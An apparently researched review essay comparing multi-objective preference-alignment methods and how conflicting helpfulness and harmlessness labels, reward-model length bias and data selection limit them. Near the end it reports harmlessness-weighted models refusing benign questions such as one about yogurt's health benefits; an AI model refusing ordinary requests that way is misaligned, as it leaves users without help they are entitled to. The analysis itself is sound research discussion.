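Vári-Kakas and colleagues do not prove convergence, and the change removes MGDA's guarantee. The shortest average of the scaled gradients reduces every loss, but the algorithm doesn't use that vector. With the earlier gradients, (4, 1) and (−1, 1), and losses of 0.7 and 0.1, the coefficients are about 0.76 and 0.24, and the update is (2.79, 1). Its dot product with the second gradient is −1.79, so the second loss rises. That may be acceptable for an objective the model has nearly learned, but the paper claims that the method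 always finds a shared direction of improvement, and it does not. Using aᵢ/Lᵢ as the coefficients would restore the guarantee.

In a toy problem with two parameters, MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal loss weighting. Both losses had the same optimum, so the problem tested speed but not how the method handles trade-offs.

On UltraFeedback, Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained for all four objectives and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with the highest-rated response in the dataset. These are the win rates minus the loss rates for overall quality, in percentage points:

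| Method | Gemma 2 (2.6B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| DPO on summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal loss weighting | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled led equal loss weighting by about 1 point on each model, and by 0.3 to 1.4 points on each of the four objectives. These differences are very small, and the significance tests compared each method only with the untrained model. With Gemma, only MGDA-Decoupled had a significant overall improvement over the untrained model.

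Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the gains were small partly because UltraFeedback's objectives overlap. They expect more benefit where objectives conflict strongly, as helpfulness and harmlessness can, but they did not test this. They also left out MODPO because it needs reward models. MGDA-Decoupled does not take objective weights as input, so a developer cannot directly specify that harmlessness should count twice as much as helpfulness.

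## How conflicts and labels in the data limit every weighting

A weight only changes how strongly training favours one response over another, whether a method applies it to a loss, a pair or a gradient. If every pair in the training data contains a helpful but harmful answer and a harmless but useless one, changing the weights can't add an example of an answer that is both helpful and harmless.

### The missing response

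The table below shows an example dataset with three requests and two responses to each. Each response has a score for helpfulness, followed by one for harmlessness. The last column describes answers that nobody wrote for the dataset.

| Request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Safe, useful answer (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make methamphetamine | 3, −4 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Lose 10 kg in a week | 3, −2 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |
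| Open a locked front door | 3, −1 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

For each weight on helpfulness, w, one can pick the response with the highest weighted sum from the two in the dataset:

| w | Requests that get the harmful answer | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.57 | Door | 1 | 1 |
| 0.57 to 0.67 | Door, weight loss | 2 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.67 | All three | 3 | −2.33 |

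If the dataset also included the missing answers, they would win at every weight up to 0.75, with averages of 1.67 and 2. At w = 0.6, this would lower helpfulness by a third of a point and raise harmlessness by 2.33 points. No weight produces a trade-off close to that with the original six responses.

The same gap appears in the loss, even though training adjusts probabilities instead of picking from a list. Suppose the reference model answers the first request with the recipe 50% of the time, a refusal 40% and the safe, useful answer 10%. The second row below shows the ideal model for the weighted sum with β = 1 and w = 0.5. The other two models have the same ratio of recipe probability to refusal probability as the ideal model.

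| Model | Recipe | Refusal | Safe, useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Ideal | 16.5% | 59.1% | 24.4% |
| Useful answer unchanged | 19.6% | 70.4% | 10.0% |
| Useful answer lost | 21.8% | 78.2% | 0% |

The log-ratio gap d is the same for the last three models, so their loss on this pair is the same too, however many labels the pair has. This is true of loss weighting, MODPO and SPO. Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it would sample the useful answer about one time in ten at the start and could then reward it.

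Conflicting labels limit what the preference pairs can teach, but they do not rule out improvement on both objectives, because a model may still learn to write good answers from other prompts or from its earlier training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports results for a subset of preference data on which helpfulness and honesty labels disagree. MODPO scored 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.34 for honesty, compared with 0.58 and 0.30 for the untrained model, and DPO soups did about as well.

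In the same test, a single DPO model trained on both sets of labels fell to 0.34 and 0.07, far below the untrained model. If the two labels had equal weight, their ideal target would leave the odds between the two responses unchanged, so that target doesn't explain the collapse. Probability may have moved to responses outside the pairs, which the loss doesn't directly control.

### Raising the share of conflicts from 0% to 90%

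To test the effect of conflicts, Li and colleagues trained models on equal-sized subsets of the data in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflict pairs, then compared the Pareto fronts. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity for HelpSteer. The researchers ran DPO soups and MODPO with Alpaca-7B as the base model, and also ran DPO soups on BeaverTails with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B.

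The fronts fell steadily for both methods and both datasets as the share of conflicts rose. Helpfulness and harmlessness fell further than correctness and verbosity. At 90% conflict, the front for DPO soups was close to the scores of the model before preference training. Llama 2 started from better scores than Alpaca, but its front fell in the same way.

With fewer conflicts, however, the range of scores that the weights could reach generally narrowed, so the models were less steerable. Li and colleagues suggest that limiting conflicts makes the data less varied, which stops a model from reaching high scores on a single objective.

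A simple approximation accounts for both findings in DPO soups. Let c be the conflict rate. Let **a** be the change in parameters from training on agreeing pairs alone, and **b** the change from training on conflict pairs with their helpfulness labels. At the start of training, reversing a label reverses its gradient, so harmlessness labels on the conflict pairs give −**b**. For small updates, the two models move by

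helpfulness model: (1 − c) · **a** + c · **b**

harmlessness model: (1 − c) · **a** − c · **b**

and averaging them with weight w on helpfulness gives

soup: (1 − c) · **a** + (2w − 1) · c · **b**

The first term improves both objectives, but it shrinks as conflicts increase, and at c = 0.9 only a tenth of it remains. The second term trades one objective for the other, and only it depends on w. At equal weights the second term vanishes, leaving only the first, so the soup barely moves from its starting point. Even when the front passes close to the untrained model, the models at either end can still differ a lot from it.

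With no conflicts, the second term is zero at every weight. The two objectives then have identical labels, so both models learn the same thing and averaging them changes nothing. Likewise, if helpfulness and harmlessness have the same labels in MODPO, their learned rewards should be the same, and so should any weighted sum of them. The experiment's design therefore caused some loss of steerability, whether or not the data also became less varied.

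Li and colleagues explain the damage under loss weighting by saying that the two losses on a conflict pair are opposites, L₁ = −L₂. This is not exact, since both losses are positive and L₁ − L₂ = −βd. But their gradients start out equal and opposite, so they cancel at equal weights.

The experiment doesn't show whether conflict pairs do harm or only displace agreeing pairs. In a subset of 1,000 pairs, going from 0% to 90% conflict adds 900 conflict pairs and removes 900 agreeing ones. Under the approximation above, the removal alone can explain a fall at equal weights. Adding conflict pairs to a fixed set of agreeing pairs would separate the two effects.

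The BeaverTails results also deserve more weight than those for HelpSteer. After Li and colleagues removed long responses and ties, HelpSteer had 970 training pairs, compared with 9,000 for BeaverTails.

The paper's main comparison of methods used the datasets without controlling the conflicts in them. MODPO generally had a better Pareto front than DPO soups and loss weighting, which agrees with the original MODPO results.

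### Keeping only the pairs that agree

If conflicts between objectives limit the Pareto front, one option is to train on pairs without them. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response is better on all the objectives, and they use gradient analysis to argue for training on such pairs.

On one pair, the DPO gradient for each objective is a number times the same vector. If the labels agree, both numbers have the same sign, so a small enough step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. If the labels conflict, the signs differ, and any step that changes d lowers one loss and raises the other.

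This guarantee covers only the losses on that pair. All pairs share the model's parameters, so a step that helps on one pair can still raise the losses on another. Consistency also depends on the rejected response. A flat refusal that scores (0, 2) forms a consistent pair with a rude, useless and slightly harmful answer that scores (−1, −1), and training on that pair teaches the model to refuse.

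Filtering can't supply missing answers either. In the dataset of three requests, every pair is a conflict pair, so filtering for consistent pairs would leave nothing to train on. Someone would have to write or generate consistent pairs first.

There is also direct evidence that some conflict pairs are worth keeping. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) introduces OGC-DPO, which selects preference pairs within a fixed budget. In one test, a variant that replaced conflict pairs with agreeing ones under the same budget had a lower average reward in all nine settings. The differences were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF with two of the models, and smaller but consistent on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

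This is the opposite of what one would expect from Li and colleagues' fronts, where replacing conflict pairs with agreeing ones raised the scores. How the pairs were chosen may explain the difference. Li and colleagues fixed the share of conflicts in advance, at up to 90%, whereas OGC-DPO selects pairs by their novelty and by how much the model is expected to learn from them on each objective. Conflict pairs often rank highly because no single model can fit both labels, which leaves a large error on at least one objective. A few well-chosen conflicts could therefore be useful even if a dataset made up almost entirely of them is not.

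Liu and Yan's test of hard filtering used a measure that favoured training on conflict pairs. The OGC-DPO test compared average rewards, so it is better evidence for keeping those pairs.

### Predicting trade-offs before training

If conflicts determine how well two objectives combine, counting them might show in advance whether one model can serve both. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this with MODPO on seven pairs of objectives. The first objective was always helpfulness, and the second was correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity from HelpSteer, or honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness from UltraFeedback. They trained verbosity twice, once to reward more detail and once to reward less, which made eight settings.

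Two measurements were taken before training with MODPO. The first was the conflict rate among pairs labeled for both objectives, excluding ties. The second was the correlation between the two objectives' scores when a reward model called ArmoRM scored the reference model's answers to 400 prompts. A high correlation means that the reference model's more helpful answers also tend to score well on the other objective.

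They then trained MODPO at five or six weights per setting and scored its answers to the same prompts. The fourth column below gives their count of the weights at which MODPO improved on the reference model in both objectives. The last column repeats the count, using only average scores, for answers that the same models generated with limits on repetition.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Both improved | Both improved, repetition limited |
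|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 | All |
| More detail | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 | All |
| Less detail | 77.4% | 0.16 | None | None |
| Honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | None | All |
| Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | None | All |
| Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | None | None |

On HelpSteer, which has human scores, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and coherence rarely conflicted with helpfulness, and MODPO improved both objectives at every weight. For example, at w = 0.1 helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Asking for less detail conflicted with helpfulness on 77.4% of pairs, and there the weight produced a clear trade-off, from short answers at low weights on helpfulness to helpful answers at high weights.

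On UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 scores, MODPO's score on the second objective fell at every weight. On truthfulness, the reference model scored 0.602 and the MODPO models scored between 0.419 and 0.507. These results contradicted the prediction that MODPO would improve both objectives, which was based on correlations above 0.8 and conflict rates below 20%.

### Length and repetition

ArmoRM may have given the MODPO models' answers low scores because they were long and repetitive, even where the two objectives were compatible. The UltraFeedback reference model's answers averaged 234 words, while those of the MODPO models trained on the same data averaged between about 600 and 970. Most of the MODPO answers were repetitive, and for some models more than 95% repeated at least one four-word sequence.

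To check, Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again without retraining the models, this time with a penalty on repetition and a block on repeated sequences of four tokens. Average answer length fell by 59% on UltraFeedback and 49% on HelpSteer. On UltraFeedback, helpfulness scores rose by 0.14 on average and scores for the second objective by 0.13. On HelpSteer, the average scores barely changed.

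The last column of the table compares these new answers with the reference model's answers under the same limits. Honesty and instruction-following now improve along with helpfulness at every weight, as expected from the measurements. But the gain in honesty is less than 0.02, which may be too small to be reliable with 400 prompts. Truthfulness still falls at every weight, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, so repetition doesn't account for all of that failure.

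The limits also change the result for two HelpSteer settings, so that complexity and greater detail each improve together with helpfulness at every weight. For complexity, part of the change comes from how gains were counted. Average helpfulness was above the reference model's at all five weights even without the limits, so Tsoi and Dönmez presumably counted only statistically clear gains. For greater detail, helpfulness was below the reference model's at four or more of the six weights without the limits and above it at all six with them. A single text-generation setting can therefore affect whether two objectives appear to conflict.

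Tsoi and Dönmez are cautious about the cause, because limiting repetition changes an answer's wording and content as well as its length, and the same reward model scored both versions. The new answers may be better, or ArmoRM may simply penalize repetition. Human judges or a different reward model could help settle this.

Comparing UltraFeedback with HelpSteer suggests that the source of the labels contributed to the problem. GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback follow length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do. HelpSteer also has a separate verbosity score, so annotators could record length there instead of in the other scores. If a label for honesty partly rewards length, training on it will lengthen answers at any weight. But the two datasets also differed in their prompts, base models and number of training steps, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human labels.

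The correlations also have a weakness, because one reward model supplied both scores. Helpfulness and coherence correlate at 0.64 in HelpSteer's human scores, but at 0.91 in ArmoRM's scores of the reference model's answers. The correlation for verbosity changes sign, from 0.26 to −0.16. Some of the difference comes from scoring different responses, but a reward model that scores good answers highly on everything would also make objectives look more compatible than they are.

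### What a conflict rate measures

Published conflict rates vary widely, even for closely related data. Researchers can measure conflict by comparing labels or by scoring new responses with two reward models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses the second method on summaries of Reddit posts, where its reward models for quality and faithfulness disagreed about which of two summaries was better in 56.4% of pairs.

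| Dataset | Objectives | Conflict rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (10,000 pairs) | Helpfulness and harmlessness labels | 53.8% | Li and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Helpfulness label and safety score | 2.5% | Liu and Yan |
| HelpSteer | Any two of five attributes | 17.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness and more detail | 22.6% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness and less detail | 77.4% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
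| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and shorter length | 57% | Liu and Yan |
| Reddit summaries | Human preference and shorter length | 58% | Liu and Yan |
| Reddit summaries | Quality and faithfulness reward models | 56.4% | *Which Preferences to Train On?* |

The conflict rates differ most between the first two rows. Li and colleagues used a label that marks which response is less harmful, and such a label exists even when both responses are safe or both are dangerous. (They call their data BeaverTails, but the version they link to is PKU-SafeRLHF-10K.) Liu and Yan used a safety score for each response and counted ties as agreement. If the score is coarse, most pairs will tie. In the release that Lou and colleagues used, only 19.0% of pairs had one harmful and one harmless response, so a safe-or-unsafe score could not produce a conflict rate above 19%. The difference in labels probably explains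 much of the gap, though the two studies also used different releases.

The two HelpSteer rates for verbosity come from the same pairs. With ties removed, reversing whether more or less verbosity counts as better turns every conflict into an agreement and vice versa, so the rates add up to 100%. A rate for helpfulness and verbosity therefore means little unless readers know which direction counts as better.

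The length limit also affects the conflict rate. Li and colleagues dropped pairs longer than 512 tokens. When Tsoi and Dönmez applied that limit, they kept about a third of the HelpSteer pairs, and their rate for more detail fell from 22.6% to 15.9%. Without the limit, their rate was higher than the 17.9% Li and colleagues found for all five attributes, which would be impossible on the same pairs because a conflict between two attributes also counts as a conflict among five.

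Two unrelated objectives conflict on about half of all pairs by chance. Li and colleagues describe a conflict rate of 53.8% as showing how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, while *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes two reward models with a slightly higher rate as ordering responses almost independently. The second reading fits the number better, because when the rate is near 50%, knowing which response is more helpful barely helps predict which is more harmless.

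Label errors also push the measured conflict rate towards 50%. BeaverTails labellers agreed on just over 60% of comparisons. If their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, each label is right about 74% of the time. Two objectives that never truly conflicted would then have opposite labels on about 39% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, a measured rate of 54% would mean a true rate of about two thirds. These figures are rough, but they show that the measured rate reflects labelling errors as well as true conflicts.

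A conflict rate counts trivial and severe conflicts equally. CoDPO's diagnostic accounts for the size of the gaps, but it still depends on the method chosen to score the second objective.

### Errors in the margin model

An error in MODPO's margin does more than shift the target for the log-ratio gap. It also changes how much the pair counts from the first step. At the start of training, the strength of the update on a pair is proportional to σ((1 − w) · m / w), and overestimating the margin by e multiplies the odds given by this sigmoid by

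exp( (1 − w) · e / w )

A scoring error of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at w = 0.5, about 55 at w = 0.2 and about 8,100 at w = 0.1. At a low weight, a modest scoring error can therefore determine whether a pair has much effect on training.

Random errors partly cancel across similar pairs, but systematic ones don't. Suppose the reward model for harmlessness also gives k points for each extra 100 words. With L for length in hundreds of words, the ideal MODPO model is then optimal for

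w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂ + (1 − w) · k · L

Lowering w to make the model more harmless also gives length more influence. The influence of length relative to harmlessness is k for every w, so no weight can separate them. Fixing this requires better labels or a reward model that corrects for length.

In the UltraFeedback experiments, answers tended to be longest when the second objective had the most weight. With instruction-following as the second objective, they averaged 972 words at w = 0.1 and 830 at w = 0.9, where w is the weight on helpfulness. The pattern was similar for honesty, but with truthfulness, length rose from 599 words at w = 0.1 to 820 at w = 0.8. The helpfulness labels probably favored longer answers too, since answers stayed long even when helpfulness had most of the weight.

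Training the reward model and the language model on the same pairs also causes errors, because a reward model that has memorised a pair's label will give that label's winner too large a lead. Suppose one response is more harmless by 1 point. A labeller would still pick the other about 27% of the time. If the reward model memorised that mistake as a gap of −4, the margin would be off by 5 points, which lowers the target d by 25 at w = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Labels from several people would reduce such mistakes. Developers could also split the pairs in two and score each half with a reward model trained on the other half, so that no pair's margin depends on its own label.

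The choice of pairs can also change what the reward model learns. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained only the reward model for the second objective, once on conflict pairs alone and once on agreeing pairs alone, leaving the helpfulness pairs unchanged. When the second objective was less detail in HelpSteer, they defined conflict by the original scores, so the more detailed response in each conflict pair was less helpful. A reward model trained on these pairs to recognise detail can succeed by recognising unhelpful answers. MODPO then reverses the sign to reward less detail, and may reward helpfulness instead.

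The results at w = 0.1 fit this explanation. With the reward model trained on conflict pairs, helpfulness was 0.691 and answers averaged 109 words, compared with 0.609 and 58 words for the one trained on all pairs. With the 512-token limit, which left only about 900 conflict pairs, answers averaged 756 words even though the margin was supposed to make them shorter. The subsets differed in size as well as content, and each result comes from one training run, so Tsoi and Dönmez treat the results as descriptive.

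MODPO keeps a separate reward model for each objective, which at least avoids the errors that mixing objectives in one model can introduce. *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, and found that the mixed models often did worse than those with a single objective.

Errors like these are hard to detect if the evaluation shares them. ArmoRM's training data included HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and the models that score helpfulness and harm on PKU-SafeRLHF were trained on datasets from the same family. If the labels favour long answers, the margin model and the evaluator may both learn that preference, and the evaluator will then score longer answers as better.

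## Changing the responses instead of the weights

If a dataset has no answers that are both safe and useful, someone has to add them. Paying people to write thousands would be expensive, so researchers have had models write them. SIPO generates better answers to the dataset's prompts and trains on those, while online methods generate new answers throughout training. Both approaches depend on what the model can write and how accurately the answers are scored.

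### Writing a third response

Li and colleagues designed SIPO (Self-Improvement DPO towards Pareto Optimality) for conflict pairs. For each one, it looks for a third response that beats both originals on every objective:

1. Train one model per objective with DPO.
2. Sample several responses to the prompt, each at a different weighting. The sampling method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), runs all the models at once and averages their scores for each possible next token in proportion to the weights.
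3. Have a mixture of the models review each response from the standpoint of each objective, then revise the response to fix the flaws.
4. Score the revised responses and the originals with the models' implicit rewards. Keep a response only if it beats both originals on every objective, and also according to merged models at every weighting. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average score.
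5. Train each model again with DPO, on pairs that rank the new response above each of the originals.

The new pairs have the same label for every objective, so their gradients don't cancel at any weighting. Training on these pairs moves all the models in a similar direction, but the differences that remain from step 1 keep the result steerable.

### What the new pairs added

The main tests used Llama 2 7B and two pairs of objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer. On both datasets, SIPO's Pareto front lay outside those of MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting. Li and colleagues report average gains on BeaverTails of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

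Part of this advantage came from MOD, the method SIPO uses to generate text. MOD beat MODPO, soups and loss weighting even when applied to the original DPO models with no further training, but it takes more compute because every model has to run for every token. MOD alone is therefore the better baseline for judging the new pairs. SIPO beat it on both datasets, by more on BeaverTails, where conflicts are more common. Adding SIPO's second round of training to DPO soups, which generate text from a single model, also improved the front on both datasets. Li and colleagues did not try adding it to MODPO.

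Two controls suggest that the new responses caused the gain. A second round of training on the original conflicting labels gave the worst results of all the designs tested, so extra training does not explain the gain. When Li and colleagues applied SIPO to agreeing pairs instead of conflicting ones, it brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD.

### When models judge their own answers

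The filter in step 4 uses no outside judge, but its choices are still informative, because selecting revised responses at random lowered the front more than leaving out the revision step did. On HelpSteer, the unfiltered version fell below MOD at some weightings.

The filter also makes mistakes, according to scores from separate reward models. On HelpSteer, the selected responses scored higher than the originals on both objectives, by 6% for correctness and 27% for verbosity. On BeaverTails, they scored much higher for harmlessness, but about 0.4 points lower for helpfulness than the responses originally labelled as more helpful. A perfect filter would have rejected any response less helpful than an original.

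A perfect filter might not be desirable, though. In the methamphetamine example, the recipe scores 3 for helpfulness and the refusal scores 2 for harmlessness, so a new response would have to beat both scores. The safe, useful answer would fail because it scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. When the request itself is harmful, probably no answer can be both more helpful, by this definition, than an answer that complies and safer than a refusal. SIPO's strict rule suits prompts where both original answers leave room for improvement. Some of the responses that the filter wrongly accepted on BeaverTails may have been useful compromises.

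Choosing from several candidates makes errors more common. Suppose none of six candidates is really better and each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, at least one passes about 26% of the time. The risk may be greater here because the same models write and judge the candidates. For example, a helpfulness model that has learned to overrate long answers will write long answers and then score them highly.

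The scoring formula in the paper would add to this problem because it omits the reference model's probability from DPO's implicit reward. This leaves only the response's log-probability, which favours short text and text that resembles the model's usual output. However, the responses selected on HelpSteer were more verbose than the originals, so a preference for short text did not dominate there. The code may also include the reference model, even though the formula does not.

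SIPO also can't select an answer that the models never write. If a model gives a safe, useful answer 10% of the time, six independent samples have about a 47% chance of including at least one. If it gives one only 1% of the time, the chance is about 6%. Revision can improve these odds, but Huang and colleagues found that even 64 samples per prompt did not raise the upper limit for purely harmful requests. Li and colleagues ran only one round of generation and say it is an open question whether more rounds would keep finding better responses.

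### Online training with weights in the prompt

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, propose MO-ODPO, which trains one model for all weightings. Each training step draws a set of weights at random and writes them into the prompt. The current model then generates two responses, reward models score both on each objective, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO loss. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced Controllable DPO, which also puts the user's conditions in the prompt.

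Suppose one response is ahead by 0.4 on helpfulness and behind by 0.2 on harmlessness. It has the higher weighted sum if helpfulness gets more than a third of the weight. The same pair therefore gets opposite labels on either side of one third, and the model can learn both because the prompts differ. If one response were better on both objectives, the label would be the same at every weighting. In online training of this kind, the model therefore learns to follow the weights only from conflict pairs.

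Gupta and colleagues report that MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than existing methods on two benchmarks and that users could steer the finished model well. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Minjae Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Sangdon Park tried to reproduce this on a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. They had no code that would run in their setting, so they reimplemented MO-ODPO with LoRA and tried three learning rates, two values of β and three distributions for drawing the weights. But the fronts stayed collapsed, meaning that the scores hardly changed with the weights in the prompt. Training for more epochs moved the fronts forward slightly but did not spread them out.

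### Why the fronts collapsed

The two teams emphasise different causes of collapse. Gupta and colleagues treat it as a risk of drawing the wrong mix of weights in training. They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter determines whether most draws fall near equal weights or near the extremes. They tuned this parameter for each benchmark, and the best values were 1.0 on one and 0.7 on the other.

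Lee and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 without success, and they suspect the starting model is the cause. If its responses hardly differ on the two objectives, changing the weights can't change the labels. The original experiments used a larger model, PaLM 2, trained it for longer and updated all of its parameters. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to their own setting rather than to MO-ODPO.

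Their other measurements support this only in part. The model was hard to steer before training, since putting weights in its prompt barely changed its answers. But the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked its responses to BeaverTails prompts in the same order only 26% of the time. If that figure holds for two answers to the same prompt, the weights should have affected the labels on most pairs. Lee and colleagues' own method also produced a wide front from the same starting model, again with LoRA, so the model was capable of one.

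The training signal may have contributed. MO-ODPO's labels record only which response has the higher weighted sum, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which takes the size of the rewards into account. Running MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B with all parameters trainable would help separate these explanations.

### Choosing the weights during training

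Lee and colleagues call their method MAESTRO. It also writes the weights into the prompt, but it changes the distribution of weights as training proceeds. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Draw weights from the current Dirichlet distribution, generate responses to 8 prompts and score them.
2. Shift the distribution towards weights at which the model scored poorly. Each parameter α_i of the distribution becomes α_i · exp(−η · g_i), where η is a step size and g_i estimates how much the average weighted score would rise if α_i increased.
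3. Draw new weights for 64 prompts and update the model with PPO on the weighted reward.

The preference distribution is adversarial because the model's updates raise the weighted score, while the distribution's updates move it toward weights at which the score is low. Step 2 replaces each reward with a smoothed version of its rank in the batch so that the objective with the largest reward scale does not dominate.

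No fixed distribution of weights worked well for every pair of objectives. Of the three that Lee and colleagues tested, the one concentrated near equal weights was best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO also scored highest when each method was judged at its worst weighting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted score was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best of four baselines. For humour and helpfulness, it was 1.08, compared with 0.67. Training MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, compared with about 19 for reward soups and 102 for eleven separate reinforcement learning runs. The comparison did not include MODPO.

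However, a model with a low score does not always have room to improve. When two objectives conflict strongly, even the best possible model may have a low weighted score, and the adversarial distribution could keep focusing training on those cases. Measuring the shortfall from the best attainable score would avoid this, but nobody knows that score in advance.

In one example, MAESTRO produced the kind of answer that fixed pairs often lack. The prompt asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed some. At equal weights, it also advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

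Online training is not restricted to a fixed list of responses, but it is still limited by the quality of its reward models. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, models asked mainly for harmlessness refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model penalised them. The problem affected every method that Lee and colleagues tested, and choosing different weights during training would not correct it. MAESTRO still kept its lead when the second set of reward models scored the answers.

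### Whether to keep conflict pairs

SIPO replaces conflict pairs, and filtering methods remove them. This seems sensible because Pareto fronts got worse as Li and colleagues raised the share of conflict pairs. But MO-ODPO needs these pairs to make a model steerable, and CoDPO's tests suggested that hard filtering discards useful preference information. The approaches differ partly in how they handle the two labels on a conflict pair.

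Suppose response A is more helpful and response B is more harmless. A dataset with one overall label might prefer A, and plain DPO would then train the model away from everything about B, including what made it safe. DPO loss weighting keeps both labels, but at equal weights their gradients cancel at the start of training. Both methods therefore lose some of the information in the labels. A method that treats helpfulness and harmlessness separately can learn from both labels, because they don't contradict each other.

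### Buying labels for one objective at a time

OGC-DPO, the active learning method from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, applies this idea when labels are collected. It treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate label to buy. In each of six rounds, the current model generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. After a random first round, the algorithm spends a budget of 300 labels on the combinations with the highest values of

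|q − p_k| · novelty

Here q is the probability that the model currently prefers the first response, according to its implicit reward. A small estimator for each objective k predicts p_k, the probability that a labeller would prefer the first response. The novelty term is large if the pair would change the model in a direction that earlier labels for that objective have not covered.

Suppose the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Even if q is 0.55, halfway between them, each estimate is still 0.35 away from q, so the pair keeps a high score unless its direction is already well covered. This explains why conflict pairs made up 50% to 60% of the pairs chosen on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer.

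A high score does not guarantee a useful update. At 0.55, the expected gradients for the two objectives cancel under equal weights if OGC-DPO buys both labels. But it can buy only one label, and the pair then serves as an ordinary training pair for that objective. This may be why conflict pairs helped even though OGC-DPO trains one model on all objectives and combines their gradients with RACO's clipped method.

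Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings, but the loss could have come from having fewer informative pairs to choose from, whether or not conflict itself was useful. On HelpSteer, most of the chosen pairs conflicted, so the filter must have removed much of the pool, and the algorithm had to fill its budget with pairs it had ranked lower. Removing the same number of pairs at random would test this explanation.

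OGC-DPO had a higher average reward than random selection and two other active learning methods in all nine settings. With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 10.72, and random selection was next best at 9.37. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it led the next-best method by only 0.05 to 0.24 points on scores of about 70 to 80, often no more than the variation between evaluation seeds. Reward models supplied the labels and also scored the results, so human labels might favour a different selection.

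### Telling the model who won on what

The clearest evidence that a model can learn from conflicts comes from image generation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, introduce MCDPO (Multi Reward Conditional DPO), which tells the model how each pair came out on each objective. If the first image has better aesthetics but matches the prompt less well, the model receives the condition "win, lose". Write γ for this condition, −γ for its reverse and d(γ) for the log-ratio gap when the model receives γ. The loss on one pair is

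L_MCDPO = −log σ(βd(γ)) − log σ(−βd(−γ))

The first term trains the model to favour the first image under "win, lose", and the second trains it to favour the other image under "lose, win". In the earlier text example, where one response is 2 points more helpful and 3 points less harmless, the ideal gap in reward under "win, lose" at equal weights is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 3 = 2.5. Both objectives now add to this gap, so they no longer conflict in the loss.

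To generate an image, the user asks for "win" on every objective. In theory, this gives the optimal model for the ordinary weighted sum, so MCDPO has the same goal as MODPO. However, MCDPO can learn more from each pair during training.

Jang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs that each had one human label and four labels from automatic scorers. The table shows each method's win rate against the original model, averaged across six automatic scores. Every method used the same number of training pairs.

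| Training pairs | DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Conflict pairs only | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| Agreeing pairs only | 78.7% | not reported |

Filtering out conflicting pairs raised DPO's win rate by 12 points, which supports filtering. Training MCDPO on only conflicting pairs still gave 77.0%, well above DPO on random pairs. Both findings can hold because DPO was trained on one overall label, whereas MCDPO kept the five outcomes separate.

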